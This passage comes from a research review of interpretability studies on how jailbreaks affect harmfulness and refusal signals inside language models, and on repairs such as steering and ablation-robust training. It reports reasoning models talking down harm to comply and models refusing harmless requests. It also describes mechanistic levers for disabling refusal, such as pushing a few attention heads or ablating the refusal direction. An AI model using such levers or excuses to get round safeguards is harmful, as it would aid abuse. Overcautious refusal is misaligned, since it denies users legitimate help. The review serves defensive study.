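The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the last request token and a refusal direction at the last template token, each by subtracting one average activation from another, as Arditi and colleagues did. They mainly used harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted for both directions, so the directions differ mainly in the token position they come from. Their cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1.

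Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. But a refusal alone can't show whether the model judged the request harmful or was just pushed to decline.

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so a model that judged a request harmful had to give the agreeable answer. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal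 direction did not.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than push the model to refuse, since a push to refuse should favour "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because the model would still answer "No" if that direction raised its estimate of harm but also strongly favoured negative words.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the same activations to score how harmful a request looks to the model:

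harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

Here h is the activation at the last request token. A positive score means h is closer to the harmful average. The table shows how often the score was positive for successful jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Jailbreak template | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
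| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The score correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it wasn't just classifying everything as harmful. Most suffixes and templates therefore prevented refusal but left the harm detectable, except for templates in Qwen2. Persuasive rewording made the harm undetectable more often, perhaps because it changes the request itself.

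Training can also separate the two signals. After the team fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

The attack Kwon studied changes only the start of the answer, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical with and without it. A probe on those activations gave an average harm score of 0.975 to requests that the model went on to fulfil, compared with 0.055 for benign ones. The model had therefore represented the harm in these requests but complied anyway. A weaker version of the attack left 41 refusals and 29 compliant answers. Given one refused and one fulfilled request from this set, the harm score identified the refused one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, so the signal still had some influence when the push to comply was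 weaker.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and placed both in the same roleplay. Let r be the average difference between harmful and benign activations without the roleplay, and δ the same difference with it. They measured

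ratio = (δ·r) / ‖r‖²

A ratio of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and a ratio of 0 means it has vanished along that direction. For example, if r = (3, 4) and δ = (1.5, 2), the ratio is 12.5/25 = 0.5. Both versions of a request get the same roleplay, so the subtraction removes most of the effect the added text has on every prompt.

In successful attacks on models from three families, the difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the tokens that open the answer. At those opening tokens, it was also weaker when the roleplay succeeded than when the model still refused. These are averages over groups of requests, so the model may still have missed the harm in some individual requests.

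### Jailbreaks that seem to hide the harm

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change that adding the jailbreak made to the activation at the end of the instruction. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it answered prompts where jailbreaks of the same or other types had succeeded.

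The table shows how many of those jailbreaks still succeeded, averaged over the vectors. The last column gives the same average after removing each vector's component along a harm direction computed from pairs of harmful and harmless questions.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
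| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

Subtracting a vector taken from one type of jailbreak blocked most other types, including types with no obvious similarity, such as a meaningless suffix and a request for a poem. Random vectors also blocked at least about a third of jailbreaks, so disturbing the model can account for part of the effect. In Qwen, some of the effect may also come from damage, since subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered its score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 points.

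In three of the four models, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harm component, which suggests that these jailbreaks tend to suppress it. MPT is the clear exception. In the other three, what remained of the vectors still worked better than a random vector, so the jailbreaks seem to have something else in common too.

Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks made the model's activations at the end of the instruction less similar to the harm direction. But larger reductions in similarity didn't consistently go with higher success rates. One role-play jailbreak reduced the similarity relatively little in Qwen yet succeeded about 96% of the time. If jailbreaks worked only by making the model less able to recognise harm, we would expect the most effective ones to reduce the similarity most.

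### Attention heads that persist

Part of the harm signal might survive even when the total falls. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for surviving parts in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. They traced the refusal direction back through the attention heads of earlier layers to estimate how much each head contributes to it. They then compared the heads' outputs on benign requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside successful jailbreaks. This strict pairing left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2, out of about 10,000 attack prompts.

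Among the heads that distinguished harmful from benign requests, they found three groups.

| Behaviour during a successful attack | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as on plain harmful requests | 80 heads | 43 heads |
| Weaker | 21 heads | 20 heads |
| Stronger | 17 heads | 19 heads |

More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while most of the strengthened ones were in layers 5 to 12. To test the weakened heads, the team gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed those heads' outputs away from refusal. Pushing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while pushing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few early heads is therefore enough to make these models comply with most harmful requests, although real attacks may also work in other ways.

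The evidence that the strengthened heads preserve recognition of harm is less convincing. Yin and colleagues selected these heads because their output rose under attack, so their persistence is partly a result of that selection. Suppressing them lowered the average size of activity in the middle layers by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, but there was no comparison with suppressing random heads. The measure also ignores sign, so heads that oppose refusal count as much as heads that support it.

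By the same measure, the attacks had already lowered middle-layer activity by about 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2, so "robust" here means that much of the signal survived.

In a breakdown by token, the weakened and strengthened heads responded similarly to the harmful request itself. The jailbreak text around it, however, strongly lowered the output of the weakened heads and raised that of the strengthened ones. The strengthened heads may therefore be reacting to text that looks like an attack rather than to the harm in the request. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a reply-inversion test that could help settle this, in which researchers scale a single head's activity and check whether the model's judgement of harm changes.

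The stronger evidence comes from a detector that combines many components, not just the strengthened heads. On one set with equal numbers of attack and benign prompts, counting Gemma-2B's refusals as detections gave an F1 score of 0.270, while the detector scored 0.976. The activations evidently contained information that the model's refusals didn't reflect.

An earlier study, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why results depend on the attack. It tested seven attacks on five models. In each model, it tracked the attention head that contributes most to words of refusal and the one that contributes most to words of agreement. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B, scaled so that each head scores 1 on the prompts that normally activate it.

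| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewritten inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Evolved jailbreak template | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The suffix left the refusal head fully active and turned on the agreement head, as we would expect if the signal to agree outweighed the signal to refuse. Nested fiction made both heads behave much as they do on a harmless request. The pattern also depends on the model. In Vicuna 7B, rewriting the request inside another task left the refusal head at full strength. He and colleagues measured what the heads contribute but didn't ablate them, so we can't tell from these patterns which change caused the model to comply.

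### Why the studies disagree

Where each study measured harm probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else. Ball and colleagues measured it at the end of the instruction, and they acknowledge that activations there may encode the decision to refuse. When they averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the harm signal fell less in every model except MPT. They checked their harm direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would do the same.

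*JailbreakLens* shows how easily a model's signals for harm and refusal can be confused. Two of its three methods for finding a "safety" direction at the last token produced directions that translate into words such as "Sure" and "cannot", which express agreement and refusal rather than harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the last token in their many-shot measurements, so the drift towards benign prompts could mean that the signal to refuse had weakened while the model still registered the harm.

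The choice of layer may add to the confusion. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers. Ball and colleagues studied the middle layers, where the two directions are closer and a drop along one is more likely to show up along the other.

Even so, some jailbreaks seem to hide the harm from the model. Persuasive rewording lowered the harm score at the position where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that refusal had the least influence. Together, the results fit a model that usually detects harm stated openly in the request, loses some of that signal before the answer begins, and sometimes fails to detect harm that the wording conceals.

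### How much load these experiments included

None of these experiments varied the length of the prompt or of the reasoning, so they provide little direct evidence about heavy load. Yin and colleagues included many-shot prompts among their attacks, but their main results pool them with the others. Ball and colleagues left such attacks for future work and suspect that these attacks may work differently. The closest thing to a second task in their study is a jailbreak that surrounds the harmful request with unrelated ones, which was one of the two types that lowered the harm signal most. This fits the idea that extra tasks interfere with recognition, but Ball and colleagues did not compare the results with harmless requests surrounded in the same way.

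A chain of thought, like the words added in the attack that Kwon studied, comes after the request and can't change the activations there. A strong harm signal at the request is therefore not evidence about the effect of long reasoning. Long reasoning can, however, change how much of that signal reaches later tokens. Yan and colleagues' probes could still detect harm within the chain of thought, and the refusal cliff suggests that much of the change may come at the end of the chain.

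The model can attend to examples or documents placed before the request while it reads the request, so they could weaken its recognition of harm. When a harmful goal is scattered through a document, there may be no single token at which the model has recognised it.

### Reasoning that talks down the harm

Reasoning can also lead a model away from its first judgement. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied this in open models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models' reasoning sometimes included an assumption that a harmful request was for research or fiction, though the user had not suggested this, and the models then fulfilled the request. On 313 harmful requests, with reasoning set to 500 tokens, the reasoning models complied 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. In 20% to 60% of the cases where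 they complied, the reasoning contained at least one sentence making such an assumption.

When asked directly, the models still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. But the test included only harmful requests, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. Better evidence comes from the models' reasoning, which correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in more than 85% of the cases where the model later reasoned its way to complying.

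The internal measurements come from one model, s1.1-7B, and 102 cases. Yong and Bach computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm, and measured how the projections onto both changed over each sentence that excused the request. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer excused the request, keeping the earlier reasoning the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
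|---|---|---|
| Excuses the request | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten without the excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Because the earlier reasoning is identical, the sentence must have caused the difference, but it is less clear whether the model's judgement changed. A sentence about a harmless purpose may lower the projection just because of what it says, as the innocuous opening did in one of Kwon's tests. The paper also interprets the projection's sign inconsistently. Negative values indicate that the model recognises harm in the detailed example, but lower values mean less perceived harm in the table and the steering experiments. The table and the steering results at least agree with each other, since steering towards more perceived harm made the model refuse more often.

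Compliance had causes other than excuses in the reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards compliance, while the model it was built from leaned strongly towards refusal. When the researchers added as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data and retrained the model, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so a model can play down the harm and still refuse.

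## Does restoring the safety signal restore refusal?

If researchers restore refusal under load by adding a safety signal, the model must still respond to that signal, whether or not it was missing before. A useful repair must also not make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Showing the request again

The simplest repair is to repeat the request just before the model answers. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tried this on 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 7,937 requests, each pairing a question with an image, from three safety benchmarks. The models answered each request once directly and once with tools for zooming, tagging, reading text in images and running code. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 97 of 100.

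With tools, the average rate of refusal failures rose from 32.3% to 38.0%, and every model did worse on every benchmark. The tool outputs and the model's comments on them come between the request and the answer, so this is a mild and realistic form of load.

If a model used at least one tool before giving its final answer, the team discarded that answer. They then showed the model the original image and question again, switched off the tools and asked for a new answer. The added turn didn't mention safety. Refusal failures fell by 7.6% on average.

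The paper doesn't specify whether the 7.6% reduction is relative or in percentage points. A drop of 7.6 points would exceed the 5.7-point rise from tool use, which wouldn't fit the team's description of the repair as partial. If the reduction is relative, the failure rate fell from 38.0% to about 35.1%, which undoes about half of the rise. The other half remains unexplained, as does the 32.3% failure rate without tools.

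Repeating the request may not explain even the half that was undone, because the new turn also gave the model a second attempt and took away its tools. Asking for a new answer without repeating the request would have separated these effects. A different control casts some doubt on repetition as the cause. The team replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. If seeing the image again restored refusal, the fake tool should have helped, but the failure rates with the real and fake tools were almost identical (34.0% and 34.2%). Repetition may still have helped if the words of the question matter more than the image, or if the reminder has to come right before the answer.

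Among requests that the model had refused without tools, Takehi and colleagues also found more failures after more tool calls. This fits dilution, but a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to call another tool, so the number of calls may partly result from the decision to refuse. The researchers also suggest that tool use causes failures by leading the model to describe what it has seen. Among requests refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of the refusals with tools opened by summarising observations, compared with about 19% of those without. Because this comparison includes only refusals, it can't show that such openings cause failures.

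The team didn't test re-injection on harmless requests.

### Restoring a signal lost in compression

Some systems handle long inputs by using an encoder to compress the text into a smaller set of vectors, which the language model receives in place of the tokens. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether refusal survives this compression. They compressed the entire request, whereas real systems usually compress a long document and leave the question as ordinary text. Their prompts were also short, so they did not test refusal in long contexts.

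The table shows how often four models refused 156 harmful requests.

| Model | Ordinary text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Llama-2 with compression refused 3.2% of 156 harmless requests, and no other setup refused any. Nguyen and Lin attribute the drop to the encoders' training, which rewards an encoder for preserving enough meaning to reconstruct the text, but not for preserving the features that trigger refusal.

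To look for the missing signal, they trained a refusal probe on ordinary prompts and projected activations at the last prompt token onto the probe's direction. Compressing harmful requests changed the average projection from positive to negative in both models they examined, Mistral v0.2 and Llama-2. But Llama-2 still refused 85.9% of the compressed requests. Either compression distorts the probe's measurement, or Llama-2 can refuse without much activity along this direction.

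Their repair, Memory Steering, works with encoders that produce a fixed number of vectors, called memory slots. They compressed each training prompt twice, once as written and once followed by a note that the request violates safety guidelines. The average difference in slot k is Δ_k. They then changed the memory of a new request before the model read it:

m′_k = m_k + α p_k Δ_k

Here α is the steering strength and p_k is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that slot k contains harmful content. The steering added to each slot is proportional to this estimate. With α = 2, a slot with p_k = 0.9 receives 1.8 times the average difference, while a slot with p_k = 0.02 receives 0.04 times the average difference.

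The table gives refusal rates on two standard sets of harmful requests.

| Condition | Mistral v0.2, HarmBench | Mistral v0.2, AdvBench | Llama-2, HarmBench | Llama-2, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 57.5% | 62.7% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Compressed | 16.5% | 20.4% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Compressed, α = 1 | 39.5% | 67.3% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Compressed, α = 2 | 57.5% | 81.2% | 97.5% | 100% |

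Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero at every steering strength with the gate but rose substantially without it, especially in Llama-2. Steering barely changed the quality of answers to harmless requests. At α = 2, a judge model rated Llama-2's steered answer better 31 times and its unsteered answer better 32 times, with 93 ties.

These results show that a model can still refuse a compressed request, but not that Memory Steering restores what compression removed. Δ comes from an explicit warning, so steering may act like a new instruction. That could explain why Mistral refused more AdvBench requests with strong steering than it did before compression. Nguyen and Lin also report no comparison with random shifts of the same size.

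The gate worked, which is only possible if the compressed memory still contains information about harm, so compression seems to have weakened refusal without erasing that information. However, the gate was trained on one half of a dataset and tested for false refusals on the other half, so it may wrongly refuse more harmless requests if they are written in a different style.

### Repairs in reasoning models

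Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adding the refusal direction back restores refusal during long, unrelated reasoning or under a many-shot prompt. In the closest attempts, Ackerman and Panickssery used steering against many-shot attacks, and Chen and colleagues tested amplifying guardrails' attention to unsafe text.

The closest test in reasoning models uses jailbreaks that reword the request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, retrained five models, each on about 100 pairs of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The training made the activations for the jailbreak version match those for the plain one only at about six template tokens just before the reasoning begins. Afterwards, fixed attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against four of the five models. Scores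 on a general knowledge test stayed within a few points of the originals.

The team then extracted a single direction that captures much of this change. Adding it to the original model led it to refuse jailbreak prompts, and subtracting it from the retrained model led that model to comply again. At low strengths, the direction had little effect on harmless requests. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can still respond to a signal restored before it starts to reason. But the direction comes from a retrained model, so it may include a defence that training added as well as the signal that the jailbreak removed.

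In another test, Shah and colleagues replaced the retrained model's chain of thought with compliant reasoning from the original model, and the retrained model still refused in its answer. So a safety signal set before the reasoning can persist through some reasoning that favours compliance. But the substituted reasoning was about the harmful request, and thousands of tokens about a puzzle could have a different effect.

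Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) repaired the reasoning text instead, in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*. They tested six reasoning models that accept images as input. A separate model scored each reasoning step for safety, and when a score was too low, the system inserted "Wait, think safely". The attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for LlamaV-o1 on one benchmark, and from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision on another.

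Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough to redirect the model, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's choice is already readable when its reasoning starts. Telling the model to think again without mentioning safety failed to redirect it, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the effect. But the inserted phrase is an instruction, so its success doesn't show which internal signal was missing. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems hardly changed (65.2% to 65.0%), but these problems don't test whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

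### Transplanting a refusing state

One of the best-controlled restorations has no load in it at all. It comes from the attack that Kwon studied, which makes the answer begin as if the model had already agreed. Adding the harm direction had restored some refusals, so Kwon tried a vector taken from the model's own refusals. The experiment recorded the average activation over the first half of the answer, once while the model refused plain requests and once while it complied under the attack:

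d = (average activation while refusing) − (average activation while complying)

Kwon computed d from 260 harmful requests and added it to the first half of the answers to 100 other harmful requests. The table compares d with other vectors added to Qwen2.5 1.5B under the attack. The figures in the table come from separate runs.

| Vector added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Random vector, same length as d | 0% |
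| Direction separating refused from fulfilled harmful requests | 0% |
| Harm direction, tested on new requests | 42% |
| d | 74% |

Adding d to the whole answer restored only slightly more (78%), and adding it at the opening token alone restored 13%. In Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), adding d restored 69% and adding a random vector restored 2%. The text stayed coherent. When Kwon added d to harmless requests under the same attack, refusals rose from 12% to 18%.

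Kwon's operation is ordinary steering, because it adds the same vector, d, to every request. Kwon describes it as transplanting the full refusal state and concludes that this works where a single direction fails, but d is also a single direction and differs from the other in its source. Kwon measured d while the model was writing refusals, so it may partly encode the wording of a refusal. Wording alone can't explain the result, because the model would then have refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. The large gap between the two refusal rates suggests that the model still used information it had encoded about the request.

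The choice of vector also mattered in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), which tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that takes images. With steering at a middle layer, attacks succeeded 36.6% of the time on average when researchers used one fixed refusal vector, and 13.1% when they computed a separate vector for each input. If adding a standard refusal vector under load fails to restore refusal, the reason may be that researchers added the wrong vector.

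The transplant might be less selective under load. The attack leaves the harm signal at the request intact, but a long document or a series of harmful examples before the request could weaken that signal, making it harder for the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Developers could also train a model so that its refusals survive the loss of the signal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, did this by removing the refusal direction at random during training:

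h′ = h − QM(r̂·h)r̂

Q is chosen once for each layer, and M once for each token position in that layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the model loses the refusal component wherever both are 1. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, this happens at about a quarter of the places where the component could appear, and the model has to learn to refuse despite these losses.

They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests of a kind models often refuse by mistake. Some examples began with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model had to refuse. They then recomputed the refusal direction in three of the trained models, ablated it, and measured compliance on 500 harmful requests.

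| Model | Before training | Same training without ablation | Training with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

The middle column, the control, shows that more refusal training alone would have changed little. Xie and colleagues also tried five ways of constructing the direction for Llama-3, and none raised compliance above 1.3%. The trained models may still have a refusal signal, perhaps in several copies, as in Jiang's example of a network that stores the same fact twice.

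Protection against other attacks varied. For harmful requests rewritten as programming tasks, restoring the safety signal cut compliance from 87.1% to 0.2% in Llama-3 but only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral.

The models mostly kept their general ability. Llama-3's score fell from 63.8 to 63.6 on a knowledge test and from 75.4 to 72.4 on school mathematics. Ratings of conversation quality fell in all four models, by 0.4 to 1.0 points out of ten. The same training without ablation lowered the ratings by similar amounts, so the training data probably caused most of that drop.

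When Xie and colleagues left the examples with harmful openings out of the training, Llama-3 still refused with its refusal direction ablated. But when an attacker started the answer, the model complied 83.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% after the full training. Learning to refuse without the direction therefore didn't teach it to resist a push to comply. By the same reasoning, this training might help against long contexts that shrink the refusal component but do little against many-shot prompts that outweigh it, though the team tested neither case.

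### The cost in refused harmless requests

Xie and colleagues measured the trade-off most directly by varying p in Llama-3. The last column shows results for 200 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous.

| Probability p | Compliance with harmful requests after ablation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
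| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the benefit appears between 0.3 and 0.5, while refusals of harmless requests keep rising above 0.5. The effect on these refusals varies by model: compared with the same training without ablation, the preferred setting raised the rate from 20.0% to 29.0% in Llama-3 but lowered it from 43.0% to 21.5% in Llama-2 and from 36.0% to 8.5% in Mistral. The team doesn't report how often the original models refused these requests.

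Even a small rise in refusals of harmless requests matters if most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a developer permanently applies a repair with the effects of Kwon's transplant. The model would refuse about 7 more harmful requests and about 600 more harmless ones. Those effects were measured under an attack, so they don't predict ordinary use, but they show why a repair that acts on every request has to be extremely selective.

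A gate like the one in Memory Steering avoids most of this problem by acting only when a classifier detects harm, but the classifier must also work under load. Nguyen and Lin trained theirs on short prompts, and two of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed most attacks in long ones. A gate with that weakness would leave harmless requests alone but fail to switch on the repair when needed.
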